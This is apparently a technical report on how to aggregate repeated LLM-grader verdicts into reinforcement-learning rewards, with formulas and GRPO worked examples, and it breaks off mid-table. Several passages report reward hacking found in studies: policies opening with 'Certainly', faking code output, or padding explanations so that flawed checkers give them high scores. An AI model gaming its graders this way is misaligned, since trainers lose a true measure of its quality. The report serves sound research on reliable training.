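# Aggregation rules for turning multiple grader verdicts into a reinforcement learning reward

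## Why several verdicts are collected and where the rule enters training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes. The model being trained, called the policy, produces responses to a prompt. Each response receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or running code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice, essays or most open-ended requests, so trainers use a grader, which is a second language model prompted to check the response. The grader often uses a rubric, a list of separately checkable requirements called criteria.

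A grader's answer on one criterion is its verdict, usually pass (1) or fail (0). Verdicts are unreliable. The same grader may pass a response on one call and fail it on the next, and two graders may consistently disagree about it. Trainers can collect several verdicts on the same response, but the training algorithm takes one number per response, so they need a rule for combining the verdicts.

### One response through the training loop

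Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One criterion requires the response to warn that combining the two raises the risk of bleeding. The policy's response advises the user to ask a pharmacist because the two medicines can interact, but it doesn't mention bleeding. The trainer has a grader check the response against the criterion five times. The grader returns four passes and one fail, so the vote fraction, m, is 0.8.

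Trainers have at least four rules to choose from:

- Hard majority gives a reward of 1 if more than half of the verdicts pass, and 0 otherwise.
- The mean vote fraction gives m itself.
- The minimum rule gives the lowest verdict, so a single fail brings the reward to 0.
- The disagreement penalty gives the mean less an amount that grows with the spread of the scores. It comes from work on reward models, which learn from preference data to output one unbounded score per response.

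The reward means little until the algorithm compares it with others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning, is a common choice for rubric rewards too. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each response then receives an advantage:

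A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the response's own reward. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the further A lies from zero. If every response in the group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

The table shows a group of four responses to the warfarin question, with the vote fraction as the reward. Response A is the one about the pharmacist.

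| Response | Passing verdicts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if A had received one pass fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +1.34 | +0.90 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.51 |

In the last column, one verdict on response A has changed from pass to fail. The verdicts on B, C and D are unchanged, yet B's advantage doubles and D is pushed down more strongly, because each advantage depends on the mean and standard deviation of the whole group. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026), a proposal for training on noisy grader scores, gives this as a main reason why unreliable graders cause problems in GRPO, since one noisy reward can distort the update for every response in the group.

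Most rubrics contain more than one criterion, so producing a single reward requires aggregation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In explicit aggregation, a grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is a normalized sum of the results, weighted by importance. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and returns a single score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the explicit form and includes criteria for undesirable properties, so a response earns reward for avoiding them.

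With explicit aggregation, the rule for repeated verdicts acts before the weighted sum. If the bleeding criterion carries three tenths of the total weight, hard majority would add 0.06 to the whole reward compared with the vote fraction, and the minimum rule would subtract 0.24. With implicit aggregation, the rule acts on whole scores. The weighted sum also allows what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as compensation, where a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Requiring unanimous verdicts on each criterion doesn't prevent this, because the sum still lets some criteria make up for others.

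### Random scatter and shared error

Whether additional verdicts help depends on why a verdict is wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they plant known biases in a grader. They model a grader's score as a sum:

grader score = true reward + bias + noise

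The true reward is the score the response deserves under the task's real aim. The bias depends on the response. A grader that favours long or flattering answers will favour them on every call. The noise varies between calls on the same response.

For pass/fail verdicts, the pass probability, q, is the chance that a fresh call to a given grader passes a given response on a given criterion. Bias is the difference between q and the correct answer. A single verdict also differs from q because of noise, which averages zero by definition.

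Response A does not meet the criterion, so its true reward is 0. If q is 0.8, the bias is +0.8. The noise is +0.2 in each of the four passes and −0.8 in the fail, which sums to zero. A hundred more calls would keep the vote fraction near 0.8 rather than move it toward 0. Suppose instead that the response had included the warning, in a phrase that the grader overlooks on one call in five. The true reward would be 1 and the bias −0.2, but the five verdicts could be exactly the same, so nobody could tell from the votes alone which situation applied.

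Averaging several verdicts on the same response reduces random scatter, which is the variation between repeated verdicts. It does not remove shared error, a mistake that appears in most or all of the verdicts. Which errors are shared depends on which verdicts the trainer pools. If the verdicts come from five calls to one grader, all of that grader's bias is shared. If they come from five different models, only the bias that the models have in common is fully shared, and averaging can shrink the rest.

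### Where the verdicts come from

The simplest way to get extra verdicts is to call one grader repeatedly. Language models usually sample their output at random, and Patel and colleagues found that repeated calls to one grader often ranked the same responses differently. Repetition cancels only this sampling noise, not the grader's bias. Each additional verdict also requires another grader call, which Patel and colleagues note is often more expensive than generating the response. Setting the grader to answer deterministically would suppress the noise without extra calls, but the bias would remain.

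A trainer can also vary the wording of the grading prompt. Some verdicts depend on the wording, and varying it turns part of that dependence into variation between verdicts. It cannot correct what the model misunderstands under every wording, and the measured gains are modest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave five open-weight models two styles of prompt each. One asked for a direct choice between two responses, and the other asked for a rating of each response before the choice. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known better answers, errors were as strongly correlated across prompt styles as within them, with an estimated difference of 0.000 (95% interval −0.014 to +0.014).

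Using different models as graders can also dilute the biases peculiar to any one of them. Those biases matter for training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubrics under five different graders. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of grader therefore changed the score by about as much as some of the runs gained in total. A fixed panel does not remove such a bias entirely. If one grader in five always passes flattering answers, flattery can still raise the vote fraction by up to 0.2 at every step of training.

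Biases common to the whole panel remain at full strength, and they appear to be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

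effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of graders and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine graders had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many graders a trainer adds at that correlation, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among their ten graders, which makes them worth about 3.5. They caution that this figure describes the variance of the average error and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

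The benefit of adding a grader from a different model family is less settled. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between graders of the same family and 0.34 between graders of different families, and concludes that changing the prompt adds little compared with changing the family. Hossain and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on one dataset, but a small effect in the opposite direction on RewardBench. All three studies used fixed sets of items, whereas a policy in training changes its responses in reaction to the grader, so correlations measured beforehand may not hold throughout a run.

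### What each kind of error does to training

Random grading errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026) set out the arithmetic for pass/fail rewards in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic checking. Suppose a grader randomly passes 20% of bad responses and fails 10% of good ones. Good responses then earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Subtracting the group mean removes the part of the reward that every response receives regardless of quality, and the policy learns from the smaller gap. Because the errors aren't tied to any particular feature of a response, they don't train the policy to produce one.

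A stable bias differs from random error because the policy can learn to produce more of whatever triggers it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and corrupted the checker in controlled ways. Moderate random flips of the checker's verdicts delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stalled below that of a run with a clean checker. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that 0.6% of answers in that run were correct, against 85.6% with a clean checker.

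The direction of a bias also matters. Wrongly passing a bad response is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a good one when the policy can reproduce what caused the mistake. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker reject correct answers in a particular format, and the policy stopped using that format, losing time but little accuracy.

Random noise can do more than slow training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without noise, but a Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%. Elsewhere, flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Real runs also have a fixed budget, so slower training can leave the final model worse. Trainers therefore have good reason to put some resources into reducing random noise, even where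 it is not the main danger.

The main danger is overoptimization, in which continued training raises the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. Papers on prompted graders more often use the term "reward hacking". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that as the policy produces wrongly accepted responses more often, the average reward rises even though performance on the intended task declines. In the CHERRL equation, this is an increase in the bias without an increase in the true reward.

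Overoptimization is hard to observe, since a trainer who could measure true quality would have used it as the reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by using a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. Their policy had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by citing the features responsible. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and ignored superfluous ones. After 150 steps of training against it, the checker's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to add unnecessary features, in one case citing eight when three determined the decision. Training on the exact reward brought the true score to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. The size of the damage varied considerably across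 the paper's ten replications, but its direction was the same in all of them.

That flawed checker was deterministic. Five calls on a padded explanation would have returned the same inflated score five times, so the mean and the minimum would both have equalled that score, and there would have been no spread to penalize.

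## What each rule computes from the same votes

When repeated verdicts vary, the same five votes can produce a reward anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the aggregation rule.

Suppose a grader gives k independent verdicts on one item, meaning one response and one criterion, and each verdict has pass probability q. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses the same model to study how the accuracy of a majority vote changes as calls are added. The verdicts are independent only for a given item. Across a dataset, verdicts on the same item tend to agree because they share that item's q. Even for one item, independence can fail if the calls reuse hidden state on the server or receive feedback from one another. Calculations below that name no source were done for this report using this model.

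All four rules depend on the votes only through the vote fraction, m, so a small table can cover every case with five verdicts. The penalty has two versions, one using the variance of the verdicts and one using their standard deviation, and λ sets its strength in both.

| Passing verdicts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vote fraction | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
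| Hard majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1 |

Hard majority and the minimum are the same kind of rule with different thresholds. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a method for training on checklists, collects several verdicts on each checklist item and passes the item if the fraction of passing votes reaches a threshold. With five verdicts, a threshold of 0.6 gives hard majority and 1 gives the minimum. A trainer could also choose 0.8, which requires four of the five verdicts to be passes.

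### Expected reward and variance

A single verdict has an expected value of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The variances of independent verdicts add up, and dividing their sum by k divides the variance by k². For the mean vote fraction, this gives:

expected reward = q

variance = q(1 − q)/k

For hard majority, the expected reward is the probability that more than half of the verdicts pass, which is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. For five verdicts, the tail covers five, four or three passes:

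P = q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)²

For any other k, P is the sum of C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k−j) over all j above k/2, where j is the number of passes and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j verdicts out of k. The reward is always 0 or 1, so its variance is P(1 − P).

An even number of verdicts allows ties. Liu's analysis shows that if a fair coin settles them, an even number of verdicts is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. Counting a tie as a fail makes the rule stricter. At q = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.896 with either three verdicts or four verdicts and a coin toss, but 0.819 with four verdicts and ties counted as fails.

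For the minimum rule, the binomial sum reduces to a single term, k passes out of k:

expected reward = q^k

variance = q^k (1 − q^k)

With a panel of different graders, the product of their individual pass probabilities replaces q^k.

Response A to the warfarin question left out the warning about bleeding, so its true reward is 0. If its q is 0.8, its expected reward from five verdicts is 0.80 under the mean, 0.94 under hard majority and 0.33 under the minimum. Compared with the mean, hard majority moves the expected reward further from the true reward, and the minimum moves it closer. The opposite would happen for a response with the same q that included the warning.

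### What a disagreement penalty does to pass/fail votes

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define the disagreement penalty for a set of reward models as the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores. With unbounded scores, the mean and the variance are separate pieces of information. With pass/fail verdicts they are not. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average squared verdict is also m, and the variance across the votes is m − m², or m(1 − m). The penalized reward is therefore:

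m − λm(1 − m) = (1 − λ)m + λm²

The variance penalty adds no information about the response, because the variance of pass/fail votes depends only on the fraction that pass. Four passes in five always produce a variance of 0.16, whatever the reason for the dissent. The penalty only makes the reward rise from 0 to 1 along a curve instead of a straight line as that fraction increases.

On the right-hand side of the formula, m² is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the k, with replacement, are both passes. The penalized reward is therefore a weighted average of the mean vote fraction and a two-vote version of the minimum rule, with weight λ on the second. At λ = 1, four passes in five still earn 0.64, whereas the minimum over all five verdicts is 0.

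The slope of the curve, 1 − λ + 2λm, has its minimum, 1 − λ, at m = 0, so the reward increases with m over the whole range only if λ is at most 1. With λ = 2, a response that passes one check in five earns −0.12 and one that passes two earns −0.08. A response that fails every check earns 0, which is more than either.

With k votes, m can't fall between 0 and 1/k, so one pass scores higher than none until λ reaches k/(k − 1), which is 1.25 for five votes. If the variance is calculated by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, as in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), one pass ties with none at exactly λ = 1, for any number of votes.

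A penalty on the standard deviation is riskier. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, use this version with reward models, and so do Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, who subtract one full standard deviation from the mean. Applied to pass/fail votes, the formula is:

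m − λ√(m(1 − m))

At λ = 1, a response with one pass in five earns 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it ranks below a response with no passes, which earns 0. The square root rises steeply near zero, so any positive λ causes this reversal if there are enough votes. One pass in k beats none only if λ is below 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.5 for five votes and 0.1 for 101. Zhai and colleagues also subtract the average uncertainty of earlier samples from each response's uncertainty. This shifts the rewards of all responses scored at the same time equally, so the reversal remains.

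The expected reward under the variance penalty follows from the expected value of m², which is q² + q(1 − q)/k:

expected reward = q − λ(1 − 1/k)q(1 − q)

Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best when choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled responses. With that value and five votes, the expected reward is q − 0.4q(1 − q), which gives 0.74 for response A. The reward's variance has no comparably short formula, but adding up the six possible outcomes gives 0.050, compared with 0.032 for the mean.

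Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come from one expression:

reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

The expression reweights the scores in favour of the low ones, and a larger β penalizes this reweighting more. As β grows, the reweighting fades and the result approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward 0, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) keeps only the first two terms of the expression, which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

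Pass/fail verdicts are far from normally distributed, so the approximation becomes inaccurate when the penalty is strong. For four passes in five, the full expression gives 0.70 at β = 1, close to the penalty's 0.72. At β = 0.05, the full expression gives 0.08, but the penalty, with λ = 10, gives −0.8, which is below the lowest verdict. Hahami and colleagues point out the same failure in a simulated set of ten reward models and note that no reweighting of the scores could justify such a value. A trainer who wants something near the minimum on pass/fail votes can therefore get it from the full expression or a high threshold, but not by increasing λ.

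### Telling a better response from a worse one

Expected rewards alone do not show how useful a rule is, because a large gap between two responses helps little if the rewards are very noisy. One way to compare the rules is to divide the gap in expected reward by a pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two variances. Take two responses with q = 0.8 and q = 0.6 and five verdicts on each:

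- **Mean:** the gap is 0.200 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.200, a ratio of 1.00.
- **Hard majority:** the expected rewards are 0.942 and 0.683. The gap is 0.260 and the pooled standard deviation 0.368, a ratio of 0.70.
- **Minimum:** the expected rewards are 0.328 and 0.078. The gap is 0.250 and the pooled standard deviation 0.382, a ratio of 0.65.
- **Variance penalty, λ = 0.5:** the expected rewards are 0.736 and 0.504. The gap is 0.232 and the pooled standard deviation 0.231, a ratio of 1.01.

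Hard majority and the minimum both widen the gap between the two responses, but they increase the noise by more. This result depends on where the two responses lie, as other pairs show.

| Pass probabilities compared | Mean | Hard majority | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.58 | 0.35 | 2.03 | 1.68 |
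| 0.9 and 0.1 | 5.96 | 10.67 | 1.70 | 5.66 |

Hard majority best distinguishes two responses when one has a pass probability q well above one half and the other well below. At q = 0.9, the number of passes usually varies between three and five, and hard majority gives the same reward for each of these counts. The minimum works best when one response is almost certain to pass each grader and the other is not. It is almost useless for comparing two poor responses, since neither has a realistic chance of a unanimous pass.

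Despite the ratio of 10.67, hard majority ranks the two responses correctly less often than the mean does. With q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the mean places the better response strictly ahead 99.8% of the time and hard majority 98.3%. In most of the remaining cases, hard majority produces a tie. The difference is much larger with q = 0.8 and q = 0.6, where the mean ranks the pair correctly 64% of the time, ties them 21% and reverses them 14%. Hard majority ranks them correctly only 30% of the time and ties them 66%, though it reverses them only 4%. The effect of these ties depends on how the training algorithm compares responses within a group.

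When λ is at most 1, the variance penalty's reward rises with every additional pass, so it ranks every pair exactly as the mean does. Its ratios differ slightly from the mean's only because the rewards are spaced differently.

### Where each rule rewards improvement

During training, the policy changes its responses in small steps, and each step may raise or lower q a little. The slope of the expected reward with respect to q shows how much reward a small increase brings. For five votes the slopes are:

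- 1 for the mean
- 30q²(1 − q)² for hard majority
- 5q⁴ for the minimum
- 0.6 + 0.8q for the variance penalty with λ = 0.5

| Pass probability | Mean | Hard majority | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | 2.05 | 1.24 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.07 | 4.07 | 1.36 |

Hard majority rewards improvement more strongly than the mean only when q is between about 0.24 and 0.76. Above that range, hard majority soon gives little extra reward for greater reliability. If a response improves from q = 0.9 to q = 0.95, its expected reward rises by 0.05 under the mean, 0.007 under hard majority and 0.18 under the minimum.

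The minimum has the opposite weakness. Its slope exceeds the mean's only when q is above 0.67. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward by 0.1 under the mean but only 0.0003 under the minimum, so early in training a policy may get almost no signal that it is improving. The variance penalty has the same weakness to a much smaller degree. Even at q = 0, a small increase in q raises the reward 60% as much as it would under the mean.

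These slopes apply however the policy raises q. If the policy raises q by using a phrase that the grader wrongly accepts, then under the minimum, the last few points of q gained this way raise the reward as steeply as they would if they came from a real improvement.

### What happens as the number of votes grows

As the number of votes grows, each rule approaches a different limit. The mean approaches q, and the variance penalty approaches q − λq(1 − q). The variance of both rewards falls to 0, and both rewards remain graded.

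As votes are added, the expected reward under hard majority approaches 1 if q is above one half and 0 if it is below. At exactly one half, Liu gives the limit as one half for odd numbers of votes. Convergence is slow when q is near one half. A response with q = 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.68 with five votes and 0.85 with 25. More votes make the reward more consistent whether or not the grader is right, so a bad response with q = 0.6 will be rewarded almost every time if there are enough votes.

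As the number of votes grows, the minimum falls to 0 unless q is exactly 1. At q = 0.99, the expected reward is 0.95 with five votes, 0.61 with 50 and less than 0.01 with 500. Adding votes to reduce noise therefore also makes the criterion harder to pass under this rule. To have an even chance of the full reward, a response needs a q of 0.87 with five votes and 0.97 with twenty.

Even formatting mistakes matter when a response needs all five passes. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which compared 16 small models as graders, recorded how often a program could read a verdict from each grader's output. For one reasoning model, Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, the figure was 98.3%. If the trainer counted unreadable outputs as fails and these occurred independently, a response that the model would otherwise always pass would receive all five passes only 92% of the time. Its mean reward would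 fall by less than 2% on average, and its hard-majority reward would barely change.

For some graders, a trainer can obtain the large-k limits without repeated calls, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it outputs one. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using those probabilities on numerical scales. Soft scoring takes the expected score, and hard decoding takes the most probable one. With only pass and fail available, soft scoring gives q, the limit of the mean, and hard decoding gives the limit of hard majority. In the paper's tests, soft scoring agreed better with human ratings in most usable runs, which fits the idea that rounding discards useful information. When a grader reasons before giving its verdict, the probabilities depend on the sampled chain of reasoning, and another chain might produce different probabilities,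 so a single call does not fully replace repeated calls.

### Scores from 1 to 10

A grader can also give a score, such as 1 to 10, instead of a pass or fail, and the mean applies to scores without modification. If one call has variance σ², the average of k independent calls has variance σ²/k. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes the average of eight calls as an estimate of the grader's expected score.

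Hard majority has no single equivalent for numeric scores. One option is the median, which Eisenstein and colleagues use for reward models and which gives the same result as hard majority for an odd number of pass/fail verdicts. Another is the mode, the most common score. The mode ignores how far apart the scores are, which appears to lower its correlation with human scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined scores from differently worded versions of a grading prompt on three datasets. The correlation with human scores was 0.54 to 0.55 for the average and 0.44 to 0.47 for the mode.

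A stricter version in the same comparison required more than half of the scores to agree and left out items without a majority. Its correlation was 0.55 to 0.63. When those items were given their average score instead, the correlation fell to between 0.51 and 0.61, below the plain average on two of the three datasets. Much of the stricter rule's advantage may therefore have come from leaving out contested items, which in training would leave those responses without a reward.

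The disagreement penalty changes most, because the mean no longer determines the spread as it did with pass/fail votes. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 have the same mean and median, but their variances are 0 and 12.8, so the penalty can now separate the two responses. The variance estimate is imprecise, however, with a relative error that Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five normally distributed scores.

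The choice of λ also depends on the scale. At λ = 0.5, the reward for the divided scores is 5 − 6.4 = −1.4, which is below the lowest score a grader could give. If the trainer first converts the scale to run from 0 to 1, the same scores have a mean of 0.44 and a variance of 0.16, so the reward is 0.37. After shifting the scale to start at zero, the conversion divides the mean by 9 but the variance by 81, so λ would have to be nine times larger to produce the same ranking.

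When the reward is the mean score minus λ times the variance, a higher score from one grader can lower the reward. Five scores of 5 give a reward of 5 for any λ. If one of them rises to 10, the mean becomes 6 and the variance 4, so the reward at λ = 0.5 falls to 4. Raising a score lowers the reward once that score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). This protects against a single overly generous grader, but it also penalizes a response when only one grader correctly recognizes its merit.

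The minimum works on any scale, but the graders must use that scale in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that adding a constant to all of a preference-trained reward model's scores for a prompt does not change which response it prefers. If the constants differ between models, the minimum and the median are meaningless, so they trained their models to keep scores centred near zero. Prompted graders share a stated scale but may differ in severity. If one grader's scores run from 3 to 5 and another's from 6 to 9, the minimum is always the first grader's score, so the second grader has no influence.

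It is uncertain whether graded scores make better rewards overall. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 in otherwise identical training runs. The scores led to a higher mean test result in 10 of 16 comparisons and reduced ties between responses in all eight settings examined. Their advantage was concentrated in runs graded by GPT-OSS-20B, where they did better in seven of eight comparisons. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass/fail verdicts in its benchmark of graders because people can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale requires more design and more subjective calibration.

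### The order of operations in a rubric

When a rubric has several criteria, the trainer can either combine the graders' verdicts on each criterion and then add up the criteria, or add up each grader's results and then combine the totals. Suppose three graders check three equally weighted criteria, and each grader marks a different one as failed.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
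| Criterion 1 | fail | pass | pass |
| Criterion 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Criterion 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Every criterion has two passes and one fail, and every grader's total is 0.67. The order of aggregation doesn't affect the mean, but it changes the result of every other rule.

| Rule | Applied to each criterion, then averaged | Applied to the graders' totals |
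|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hard majority (median for totals) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.67 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Disagreements between graders can cancel out in their totals. Here, the three graders disagree about every criterion but give the same total, so the penalty for spread is zero. The sum of the lowest verdicts can never exceed the lowest total, so taking the minimum on each criterion is always at least as strict as taking the minimum of the totals. The difference can be large in longer rubrics. With ten criteria, five graders and independent verdicts that each have q = 0.9, the expected reward is 0.59 if the minimum applies to each criterion and 0.78 if it applies to the totals.

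Adding up criteria also smooths the reward. Ten equally weighted criteria with hard majority on each can produce eleven different rewards, so the reward is much less coarse than with a single criterion. Dash and colleagues prove that the average of K criterion judgments has a variance of at most 1/(4K) if errors are independent between criteria, and caution that correlated errors reduce the benefit. But adding up criteria also allows the compensation between them described earlier, which Dash and colleagues treat as a bias relative to strict success, where a response must meet every criterion. They show that this bias can outweigh the reduction in noise, and that longer checklists alone can't fix it.

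The minimum rule becomes lenient when a criterion has a negative weight. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes such criteria in its rubric rewards, and a response that passes one shows an undesirable behaviour and loses reward. Suppose the behaviour is recommending a dangerous dose, and four of five graders find it in the response. The lowest verdict is 0, so the minimum rule deducts nothing. To be as strict here as on positive criteria, a trainer would have to take the highest verdict, or reword each negative criterion so that a pass means the response avoids the fault.

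## How group-normalized training responds to hard and graded rewards

In GRPO, a reward affects the policy only through how far it is above or below the group mean, measured in group standard deviations. This normalization can make two very different rules train the policy identically. It also affects the choice between hard rewards, which are 0 or 1, and graded rewards, which can fall in between.

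### What normalization cancels

Adding the same number to every reward in a group raises the mean by that number, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the standard deviation by the same number, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels that too. A rubric criterion on which all the responses earn the same credit therefore has no effect on the advantages. If the responses differ on only one criterion, its weight has no effect either, so a criterion worth 1% of the rubric has the same effect as one worth 50%.

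If a group contains only two distinct rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't matter. When n of the G responses have the higher reward, the advantages are:

higher reward: √((G − n)/n)

lower reward: −√(n/(G − n))

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The better response gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whether they are one vote apart or five.

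A group with equal rewards contributes no gradient, but any difference at all, however small, produces advantages with a standard deviation of one.

### Eight good responses and one lost vote

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the warfarin question and all eight warn about bleeding. The grader checks each answer five times. Seven answers receive five passes, and the eighth receives four because the grader overlooks the warning once.

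| Rule | Reward of the seven | Reward of the eighth | Advantage of the seven | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vote fraction | 1 | 0.8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Hard majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One dissent among five graders lowers the reward slightly under the mean and reduces it to that of a total failure under the minimum, but after normalization both rules give the same advantages. The answer with the dissent gets −2.65, the lowest advantage possible in a group of eight. Under either rule, one grading mistake therefore makes the policy less likely to write an answer as good as the other seven, whereas under hard majority the mistake doesn't change the reward.

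Such groups are common once a policy does well. If each vote has a 0.98 probability of being a pass, at least one of the forty votes is a fail in 55% of groups, but hard majority gives unequal rewards in fewer than one group in a thousand.

More votes don't help when the responses are equally good. With 25 votes per answer instead of five, 98% of groups contain at least one fail. The vote fractions lie closer together, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales them back to a standard deviation of one, and all of that spread is noise.

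Additional votes do help when the responses really differ. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value f plus noise with variance τ², so that the variance within a group is roughly:

group variance ≈ Var(f) + τ²

The normalized advantages therefore reflect real differences and noise in the ratio Var(f) to τ². When the reward is the mean vote fraction, f is the pass probability q, and τ² is the vote variance, q(1 − q)/k for k votes. Suppose half of the responses in a group have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.8. Real differences then account for about 9% of the reward variance with five votes and about 33% with 25 votes. If the two halves have q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, real differences account for about 90% with five votes. So vote noise is most harmful late in training, when the responses to a prompt have become similar.

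Noise can also turn a positive advantage negative. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this for normally distributed grading noise. Subtracting the group mean leaves each response with noise of variance τ²(1 − 1/G), and the sign is wrong when that noise exceeds the response's true distance from the mean in the opposite direction. In the group with q = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the formula gives a wrong sign for about 37% of responses with five votes and 22% with 25. Because the standard deviation is always positive, dividing by it can't cause or correct these errors and only affects how strongly the policy acts on them.

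### A mixed group

Hard majority looks less attractive when responses vary in quality. Suppose the eight responses in another group receive 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 passes.

| Passes out of five | Responses | Mean | Hard majority | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +1.51 | +1.00 | +2.65 | +1.70 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.90 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.87 |
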